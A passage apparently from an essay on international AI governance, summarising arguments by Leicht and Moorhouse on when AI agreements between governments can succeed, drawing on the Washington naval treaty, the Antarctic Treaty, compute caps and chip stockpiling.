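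Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, takes a different view of timing and is skeptical of agreements that researchers design before governments have a political reason to want them. The evidence is the naval race that followed the First World War. Good arguments and high costs did not stop it, and the powers signed the Washington treaty only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. One case cannot show that early agreements always fail, but it suggests that shared uncertainty is not enough to produce an agreement if both governments still think they can win at an acceptable cost.

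Moorhouse suggests expiry dates and staged renegotiation as ways to agree early without deciding everything. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a possible review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But Moorhouse warns that whoever is stronger when talks reopen will get better terms, so both sides may race to get ahead before then, and the first deal may break down. A compute cap gives some protection against such a race, because it restricts the training runs a party would need to pull ahead. The protection would be much stronger if the agreement also stopped the parties from stockpiling chips to use once it expired.
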